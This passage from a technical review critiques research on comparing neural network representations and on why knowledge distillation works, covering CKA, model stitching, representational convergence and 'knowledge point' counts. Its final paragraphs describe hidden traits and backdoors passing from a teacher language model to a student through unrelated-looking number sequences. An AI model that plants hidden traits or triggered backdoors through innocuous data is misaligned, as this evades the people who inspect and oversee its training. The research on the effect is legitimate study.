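The same method can measure what a network loses in pruning. Liang and colleagues pruned a VGG-16 to different degrees and tried to reconstruct the original feature from each pruned version. Versions that left a smaller remainder, the part that could not be reconstructed, were more accurate. When 93.3% of the parameters were removed, the lost components looked like trivial features and noise in the pictures. These findings are in tension, because losing noise should not reduce accuracy. Either the pictures don't show something useful that was lost, or pruning also does some other kind of damage that increases with the remainder.

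Liang and colleagues also offered an explanation of born-again networks, in which each student has the same architecture as its teacher. They trained a VGG-16 and then four more generations, each learning from the labels and its predecessor's outputs. They then tried to reconstruct the last network's feature from that of each earlier network. The part they could not reconstruct was smaller for later generations. They interpret this as evidence that each network inherits its teacher's knowledge and learns more from the data.

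A simpler explanation is that each student imitates its teacher, so the newest network should resemble its recent ancestors more than its distant ones even if no generation adds anything. Reconstruction in the opposite direction could help to decide between the two explanations. If each generation adds knowledge, the newest network's feature should reconstruct the first network's well, while the first network's should reconstruct the newest's badly. If the networks merely drift, both reconstructions should get worse as the generations move apart. Liang and colleagues report only one direction, so their result fits either explanation.

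### Linear measures of similarity

Other researchers had already compared networks without non-linear maps. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for combinations of one network's numbers that correlate as strongly as possible with combinations of the other's. SVCCA does the same after dropping the directions in which a feature varies least. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced centered kernel alignment (CKA), which asks whether two networks find the same pairs of images similar. If $X$ and $Y$ hold the two networks' features, with one row per image and each column centred on zero, then

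$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures on ten networks with the same ten-layer architecture but different random starting weights. Each layer of one network should be most similar to the layer in the same position in another. CKA matched layers correctly 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and SVCCA at most 15.1%.

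Linear regression measures how much of one feature's variance a linear map from the other can explain, which is close to order-0 consistency. Its poor score suggests that Liang and colleagues' method may have the same weakness. A linear map can amplify a faint pattern in one network until it matches a dominant pattern in the other, so the two features look alike even though the networks give the pattern very different weight. CKA gives strong patterns more weight and ignores only rotations and changes in overall scale.

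Kornblith and colleagues also proved that a measure unaffected by any invertible linear map of the features gives every pair of networks the same score if each feature has at least as many numbers as there are images and the features are not degenerate. Liang and colleagues' features have tens of thousands of numbers, but this problem affects their method less than that size suggests, because its convolutional layers apply the same weights at every position of the feature grid. A 14 × 14 grid therefore supplies 196 examples per image.

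### Stitching and its pitfalls

Measures such as CKA do not account for how a network uses its features. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) cites studies in which these measures failed to detect changes that strongly affected accuracy and were sensitive to changes that did not matter. A more direct method, model stitching, joins the early layers of network A to the late layers of network B with a simple trainable layer, called the stitch, and freezes everything else. If the combination classifies as well as B does, many researchers conclude that the two networks encode similar information.

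Two networks can be stitched together successfully without having learned the same things, as Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) showed in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*. They trained one network to classify plain patches of colour and another to classify grey handwritten digits. The digit network reached 99.0% accuracy. They then stitched the colour network into the digit network and trained the stitch to match each colour to a digit class. The combination reached 100% accuracy at every layer they tried, although its input contained no digits. Random noise also worked if it came in one cluster per class. When they stitched this noise into the later layers of a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, accuracy was 100%, compared with 76.1% for the network on its own task.

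Smith and colleagues think the stitches succeeded largely because the classes formed well-separated clusters. The stitch then only has to send each cluster to a place that B already assigns to the right class. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) similarly argues that a map can succeed by producing only a few workable features, without reproducing the natural variety of B's features.

Liang and colleagues' method is less vulnerable to this problem. It fits $g$, without labels, to predict B's feature for each image. Clusters of noise could at best predict the average feature of each species, not the differences between photographs of the same species. But the method has a milder form of the same weakness. Their definition requires the same image regions to trigger the consistent parts of both features, but the loss function measures only how accurate the prediction is. If red-winged birds always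 sit on the same kind of branch, $g$ can use the feature of a network that detects wings to predict the feature of one that detects branches.

Exact matching can also be too strict because, as Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) point out in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, it penalises errors in parts of a feature that B's later layers ignore. They therefore compare what the two networks ignore as well as what they encode. They adjust random noise until A represents it almost exactly as it represents a real image. They then fit the stitch on these artificial images, using B's own responses to them as the targets, and test it on real images. If B responds differently to the artificial and real images, the stitch learns the wrong targets and performs badly. By this test, networks trained to resist adversarial images were less similar to ordinary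 networks than earlier stitching studies had suggested.

The flexibility of the map is also a concern, particularly at higher orders. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied maps that match a network's inner states to the steps of an algorithm. They proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, unrestricted non-linear maps can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, such maps achieved a perfect score on language models with random weights, even though those models cannot do the task. The proof does not carry over directly to Liang and colleagues, who compare two networks and allow only a couple of ReLU layers, but it does show why a match at a high order is weaker evidence of shared knowledge than a match at order 0.

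*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests stitching from a network with random weights to find out how much the map learns by itself. Liang and colleagues report no such baseline, so part of the consistency they measured may have come from $g$.

### Do networks converge?

Other researchers now study whether good networks end up with similar knowledge, as Liang and colleagues expected. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that more capable models represent the world in increasingly similar ways, even when some learn from images and others from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but says there is no consensus on what the models are converging to.

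Some of that evidence came from faulty measurement. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that scores such as CKA rise with a network's width even when two networks have nothing in common. Depth also inflates the scores, because researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers, and a deeper network has more pairs. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs so that the features no longer corresponded, recalculated the score many times, and counted only how far the original score exceeded these chance scores. The upward trend in CKA largely disappeared. Models still agreed on which items are each other's nearest neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

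Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge only locally. You, Jang and colleagues (2026) disagreed in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* They noted that CKA, unlike a neighbour count, both covers the whole dataset and depends on numerical similarities. To separate these two properties, they connected all the items in each model with the shortest possible network of links and counted the links that two models shared. This measure covers the whole dataset but does not compare distances. Agreement still generally rose with the models' capacity. When they also required the lengths of the links to match, the trend flattened, both for these links and for nearest neighbours. Models therefore seem to converge on which items belong together, and much less on how far apart they are.

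*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can assess a claim of convergence until its proponents specify which differences between features they will ignore. Liang and colleagues' notion of order was an early attempt to specify this. At order 0, for example, they ignore any difference that a linear map can remove. The map may stretch distances freely, but it must reproduce B's feature values, which is stricter than requiring the networks to agree on which inputs are neighbours. Two ResNet-34s with an instability of 0.776 could therefore agree on which birds look alike.

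## Why distillation works, by counting knowledge points

Reconstructing one network's feature from another's shows how much the two share, but not which parts of an image either one relies on. To explain distillation, the lab returned to information discarding and turned it into a count. Cheng and colleagues compared a student with a baseline network, which had no teacher, and proposed three hypotheses:

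1. The student learns more knowledge points, the regions from which it discards relatively little information.
2. The student learns different knowledge points at the same time, while the baseline learns them one after another.
3. The student makes fewer detours, meaning that it learns fewer points that it later drops.

The idea is that the teacher has already found the useful regions, so training the student to reproduce the teacher's feature pushes it towards all of those regions from the first epoch. Zhang and colleagues called these regions "visual concepts" in the 2020 paper and renamed them "knowledge points" in 2022.

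### How the lab counts

The researchers divide each image into a grid of 16 × 16 cells and measure the discarding $H_i$ of each cell, using the same width of noise for all its pixels. Cell $i$ is a knowledge point if

$$\overline{H} - H_i > b,$$

where $\overline{H}$ is the average over the background cells and the threshold $b$ is usually 0.2. Because $H_i$ is the logarithm of the noise width plus a constant, this threshold means that the cell tolerates noise less than 82% as wide as a typical background cell does. That is a fairly low bar. The foreground ratio is the share of an image's knowledge points that lie on the object, averaged over images.

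For the second hypothesis, Cheng and colleagues find the epoch $\hat{m}$ at which the network has the most foreground points in a given image. They then add up how far the weights have moved by that epoch:

$$D = \sum_{k=1}^{\hat{m}} \frac{\|w_k - w_{k-1}\|}{\|w_0\|},$$

where $w_0$ are the initial weights and $w_k$ the weights after epoch $k$. A low mean of $D$ over the images indicates fast learning, and a low variance indicates that the images reach their peaks together. (The 2020 paper calls this variance a standard deviation.) Neither number shows directly whether a network learns different points simultaneously. If a network learned the head of every bird in epoch 3 and the wing in epoch 5, all the images would peak together and the variance would be zero, although the network had learned the two parts one after the other.

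The metric for detours is the share of points kept,

$$\rho = \frac{|S_M|}{|S_1 \cup S_2 \cup \dots \cup S_M|},$$

where $S_j$ is the set of foreground points after epoch $j$ and $M$ is the last epoch. Since it leaves out the background, it cannot detect the lab's own example of a detour, in which a network first uses the tree branch behind a bird and later drops it.

### The main result

In most of the experiments, the teacher, student and baseline share an architecture. The researchers choose one layer and train the student's layers up to that point solely to reproduce the teacher's feature. They then freeze those layers and train the ones above on the labels, so the labels do not directly affect the student's knowledge points at the chosen layer.

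The clearest results come from VGG-16 on CUB200-2011, at the first fully connected layer, in which every output depends on every input.

| Metric | Student | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Foreground points | 43.77 | 22.50 |
| Background points | 8.73 | 11.27 |
| Foreground ratio | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Mean weight distance | 0.64 | 2.38 |
| Variance of weight distance | 0.06 | 4.98 |
| Share of points kept | 0.66 | 0.50 |

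All six differences go in the predicted direction, but the last, in the share of points kept, is weaker evidence than it looks. The student ended with 43.77 foreground points, 66% of all it ever had, so it had about 66 in total and dropped about 23. The baseline ended with 22.50, half of about 45, so it also dropped about 23. These figures are rough because they come from dividing one average by another, but they suggest that the student made about as many detours as the baseline and kept a larger share only because it ended with more points. The same calculation for VGG-19 gives about 27 dropped points for the student and 25 for the baseline.

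To check whether the results depended on their settings, Zhang and colleagues repeated the measurements on VGG-16 and VGG-19 with grids of 8 × 8 and 28 × 28 cells and with thresholds of 0.15 and 0.25. The student had at least 50% more foreground points every time.

### The teacher's head start

The gap depends on the teacher. In these experiments, the lab pre-trained the teachers on ImageNet and then fine-tuned them on birds, but trained the baselines from scratch. The table therefore compares a distilled network that benefits indirectly from ImageNet with a baseline that does not.

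Cheng and colleagues also tried a VGG-16 teacher trained from scratch. Its student had 29.57 foreground points, so the lead over the baseline fell from 21 points to 7. On photographs of land mammals from the ILSVRC-2013 dataset, the lead disappeared. The student of the pre-trained teacher had 56.29 points against 36.06 for the baseline, but the student of the teacher trained from scratch had 35.98 against 36.47. The 7-point lead on birds may not come from distillation alone, because the teacher trained from scratch used data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, and the papers mention none for the bird baselines.

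Zhang and colleagues describe a pre-trained teacher as the more common case in real applications. The comparison is therefore useful to an engineer who has such a teacher, but isolating the effect of distillation would require a baseline with the same pre-training. In one of their own experiments, they fine-tuned a pre-trained VGG-16 without a teacher on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller collection of photographs. It gained foreground points faster and with fewer detours than a network trained from scratch, so pre-training alone can produce effects that the lab attributes to distillation.

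The 2022 experiments on text and on point clouds (3D objects represented as sets of points) have a similar weakness. For text, the teacher was a pre-trained BERT, while the student and baseline trained only on the task's dataset. For point clouds, the teacher trained on the whole dataset, and the student and baseline trained on 10% of it. In question answering, the student had 8.46 foreground points, here words related to the answer, against 3.58 for the baseline. In classifying sentence sentiment, it had 1.31 against 0.68.

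### Where the hypotheses fail

Even with this advantage, the student did not always have more points than the baseline. In DGCNN, a point-cloud network, it had fewer foreground points in both layers tested, with 84.44 against 102.53 in one and 54.25 against 119.08 in the other. On Tiny ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues report that students gained an average of 3.9 foreground points and 1.1 background points. These averages match their results only without VGG-19, whose student had slightly fewer points of both kinds. With VGG-19 included, the gains are about 3.2 and 0.9.

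Cheng and colleagues blame the failures of the second and third hypotheses on the shallowness of AlexNet and VGG-11. They argue that a shallow network overfits less and so learns more when it trains without a teacher. But the hypotheses also fail in the much deeper ResNets. At the last fully connected layer of ResNet-50, the student's mean weight distance on birds was 926.61, compared with 111.18 for the baseline, and the student kept a smaller share of its points. The first hypothesis also fails at that layer, and in all three layers tested in ResNet-152, though by narrow margins.

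Another of Cheng and colleagues' explanations conflicts with their own definition of a knowledge point. In one layer of the VGG-16 trained on mammals, the student had more foreground points than its teacher, which they attribute to the teacher's higher background average $\overline{H}$. Under their definition, a higher $\overline{H}$ makes it easier for a cell to count as a knowledge point, so on its own it should have raised the teacher's count.

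### Do more points mean a better network?

The count can explain why distillation works only if it is connected to performance. Neither paper's results tables give the test accuracies of the students and baselines, so a reader cannot check whether the networks with more points classified better. Zhang and colleagues do show that one student's accuracy rose with its foreground ratio over the epochs of training, but two quantities that both improve during training will correlate even if neither affects the other.

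A comparison between architectures gives some reason for doubt. When trained without a teacher, ResNet-50 had about 42 foreground points on birds, nearly twice as many as VGG-16. Yet when Liang and colleagues trained both networks from scratch on the same dataset, ResNet-50 was clearly less accurate. This is only suggestive, because the two sets of experiments differ in other ways.

The lab has acknowledged the gap between the count and performance. In 2021, Li, Wang and Zhang argued in *Visualizing the Emergence of Intermediate Visual Patterns in DNNs* that the 2020 count does not reflect how well a region helps to tell classes apart. They count a region as a knowledge point if its part of the feature favours some class with a probability above 0.4. They call the point reliable if that class is correct and unreliable otherwise. In a VGG-16, the share of reliable points rose from 33% in a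 middle convolutional layer to 63% in the last one.

When Li and colleagues applied this method to distillation, students had fewer reliable points than their teacher. The shortfall was greater when they matched a layer further from the one they measured. This shows that matching one layer does not transfer everything in the others. However, they did not compare the students with a baseline, so the result does not test the first hypothesis.

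The 2021 method also needs no outline of the object. In the 2020 and 2022 papers, someone has to mark the background to compute the background average $\overline{H}$, so even the basic count depends on annotation, although the papers say that they define knowledge points without human annotations. Nobody has to label parts such as heads or wings. For text, the researchers themselves decided which words were relevant.

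Adhane, Dehshibi and colleagues (2024), in *On Explaining Knowledge Distillation*, criticise this requirement and doubt that entropy is reliable when the data are highly correlated. Their own method statistically removes what the student's and baseline's features have in common and maps what is left. In one set of experiments, the teacher and student were both ResNet-50, so the teacher was no larger. Features found only in the student focused on textures and parts of the object, while those found only in the baseline were more diffuse and often covered the background. This independently supports the lab's claim that distillation directs a network towards the object, but not its claim that the student learns more points.

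### Matching outputs instead of features

The 2022 paper mainly aims to explain feature matching, and an experiment with the ten largest classes of the MSCOCO dataset shows why. When the student matched only the teacher's ten outputs, it had fewer foreground points than the baseline in all four architectures, for example 31.35 against 35.09 in VGG-16. Zhang and colleagues took this to confirm that matching outputs mainly steers the student towards images on which the teacher is confident.

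The experiment did not measure which images influenced the student, so it shows that the count can fall but not why. The paper also does not report the ten-class students' accuracy. If they were more accurate than their baselines, distillation can work without adding knowledge points; otherwise, the main hypothesis may still hold. On the 200 bird classes, where the outputs carry more information, the hypothesis usually held.

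### Rival explanations

The strongest argument for soft targets is statistical. Suppose that birds in photographs as blurred as a certain one are crows 80% of the time and ravens 20% of the time. A hard label gives only one species, while a good teacher gives the probabilities, which are less noisy. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) accordingly treats teacher and student as estimators of class probabilities. Aditya Menon and colleagues derived a bound on the gap between a student's true error $R$ and its error $\hat{R}$ on $N$ training images:

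$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R - \hat{R})^2\big] \le \frac{1}{N}\,\mathrm{Var}\big[t(x)^{\top}\ell(x)\big] + O\big(\mathbb{E}\,\|t(x) - t^*(x)\|\big)^2.$$

Here $t(x)$ are the teacher's probabilities, $t^*(x)$ are the true ones, and $\ell(x)$ lists the student's loss for each possible class. Soft targets can reduce the first term because they vary less than single labels, but the teacher's errors increase the second. A teacher can therefore help even if it is no larger than the student, as in the puzzling case of born-again networks.

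Furlanello and colleagues' re-weighting explanation depends on the teacher's confidence in the correct class. If a teacher gives "crow" a probability of 0.95 for a clear photograph and 0.40 for a blurred one, the blurred one pushes an untrained student towards "crow" less than half as strongly, so the student learns more from clear examples. Label smoothing, which needs no teacher, gives the correct class a fixed value such as 0.9 and divides the rest equally among the others. If distillation worked only as label smoothing does, the teacher's knowledge of individual images would be irrelevant.

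Song, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Knowledge Transferred by Response-Based Teacher-Student Distillation*, compared these ideas by replacing parts of a weak teacher's outputs with those of a strong teacher. Replacing only the confidence in the correct class worked about as well as replacing everything, so the teacher's confidence seems to matter more than the resemblance between classes such as crows and ravens. On images the weak teacher classified correctly but with less confidence than the student, smoothed labels gave results close to the strong teacher's. But changing the outputs on images the teacher misclassified made the student worse. Label smoothing can therefore replace only part of what a teacher provides.

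Whether students learn "more" than baselines also depends on what one counts. In *What Do Students Learn?*, a study of output matching, Kang and Kim (2026) trained 20 ResNet-18 students, 20 baselines and 20 ResNet-152 teachers on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. They broke the networks' features into components that recur across networks and counted how many each network used per image. Baselines used about 71, students 60 and teachers 59. Kang and Kim conclude that soft targets suppress rare components that fit only a few images. This does not directly contradict the lab's claim that students learn more, because one component can respond to many regions of an image.

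Multi-view learning, a theory that Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li proposed in 2020, comes closest to the lab's account. It assumes that most images of a class contain several clues, such as a bird's head and wing, each of which is enough to identify the class. A single network tends to learn only some of these clues, because those already classify most training images correctly. Which ones it learns depends on its random starting weights. A teacher that combines several networks has learned more of the clues, and its soft targets carry information about them. If one crow's wing looks slightly like a raven's, the small probability that the teacher assigns to "raven" trains the student to use the wing. In born-again networks, the student learns its teacher's clues in addition to those it would have learned on its own.

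Like the lab's first hypothesis, this theory predicts that a student should rely on more regions than a baseline. It also explains why that would make the student more accurate, since when one clue is hidden in an image, another may still be visible. The lab's experiments do not test the theory well, because the student's lower layers learn only from the teacher's feature and have little chance to add clues of their own.

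### What else a student inherits

*How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) cites evidence that larger teachers do not always produce better students, and argues that distillation itself adds distortions. It therefore seems unsafe to assume, as the lab's first hypothesis does, that a student will move towards whatever its teacher does well.

*Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers* (2026) shows why the choice of baseline matters. It compared the scores that networks gave to encrypted internet traffic. Every student's scores resembled one teacher's more than another's, but so did the scores of a network trained without a teacher. The study had to subtract this existing resemblance to measure what distillation had added. The distilled students picked up some of their own teacher's pattern of scores, but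 not its ability to detect unknown traffic or to match its confidence to its accuracy. A network trained without a teacher detected unknown traffic just as well after a single number was adjusted.

A student can also inherit traits from data that seem unrelated to those traits. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a language model a preference, such as a liking for owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. A second model trained on these numbers also came to prefer owls, if both models had started from the same or a closely matched base model. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) applies this design to benchmark knowledge and to backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off. It compares students that learn from sampled numbers with students that match the teacher's full output probabilities.

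Counting knowledge points in the training data would not reveal this kind of transfer, because nobody could mark any part of a list of numbers as relevant to owls. The transfer also depends on the teacher and student sharing a starting point, which suggests that a student can move towards its teacher's weights in general, not only towards the regions or words the teacher uses for the task.
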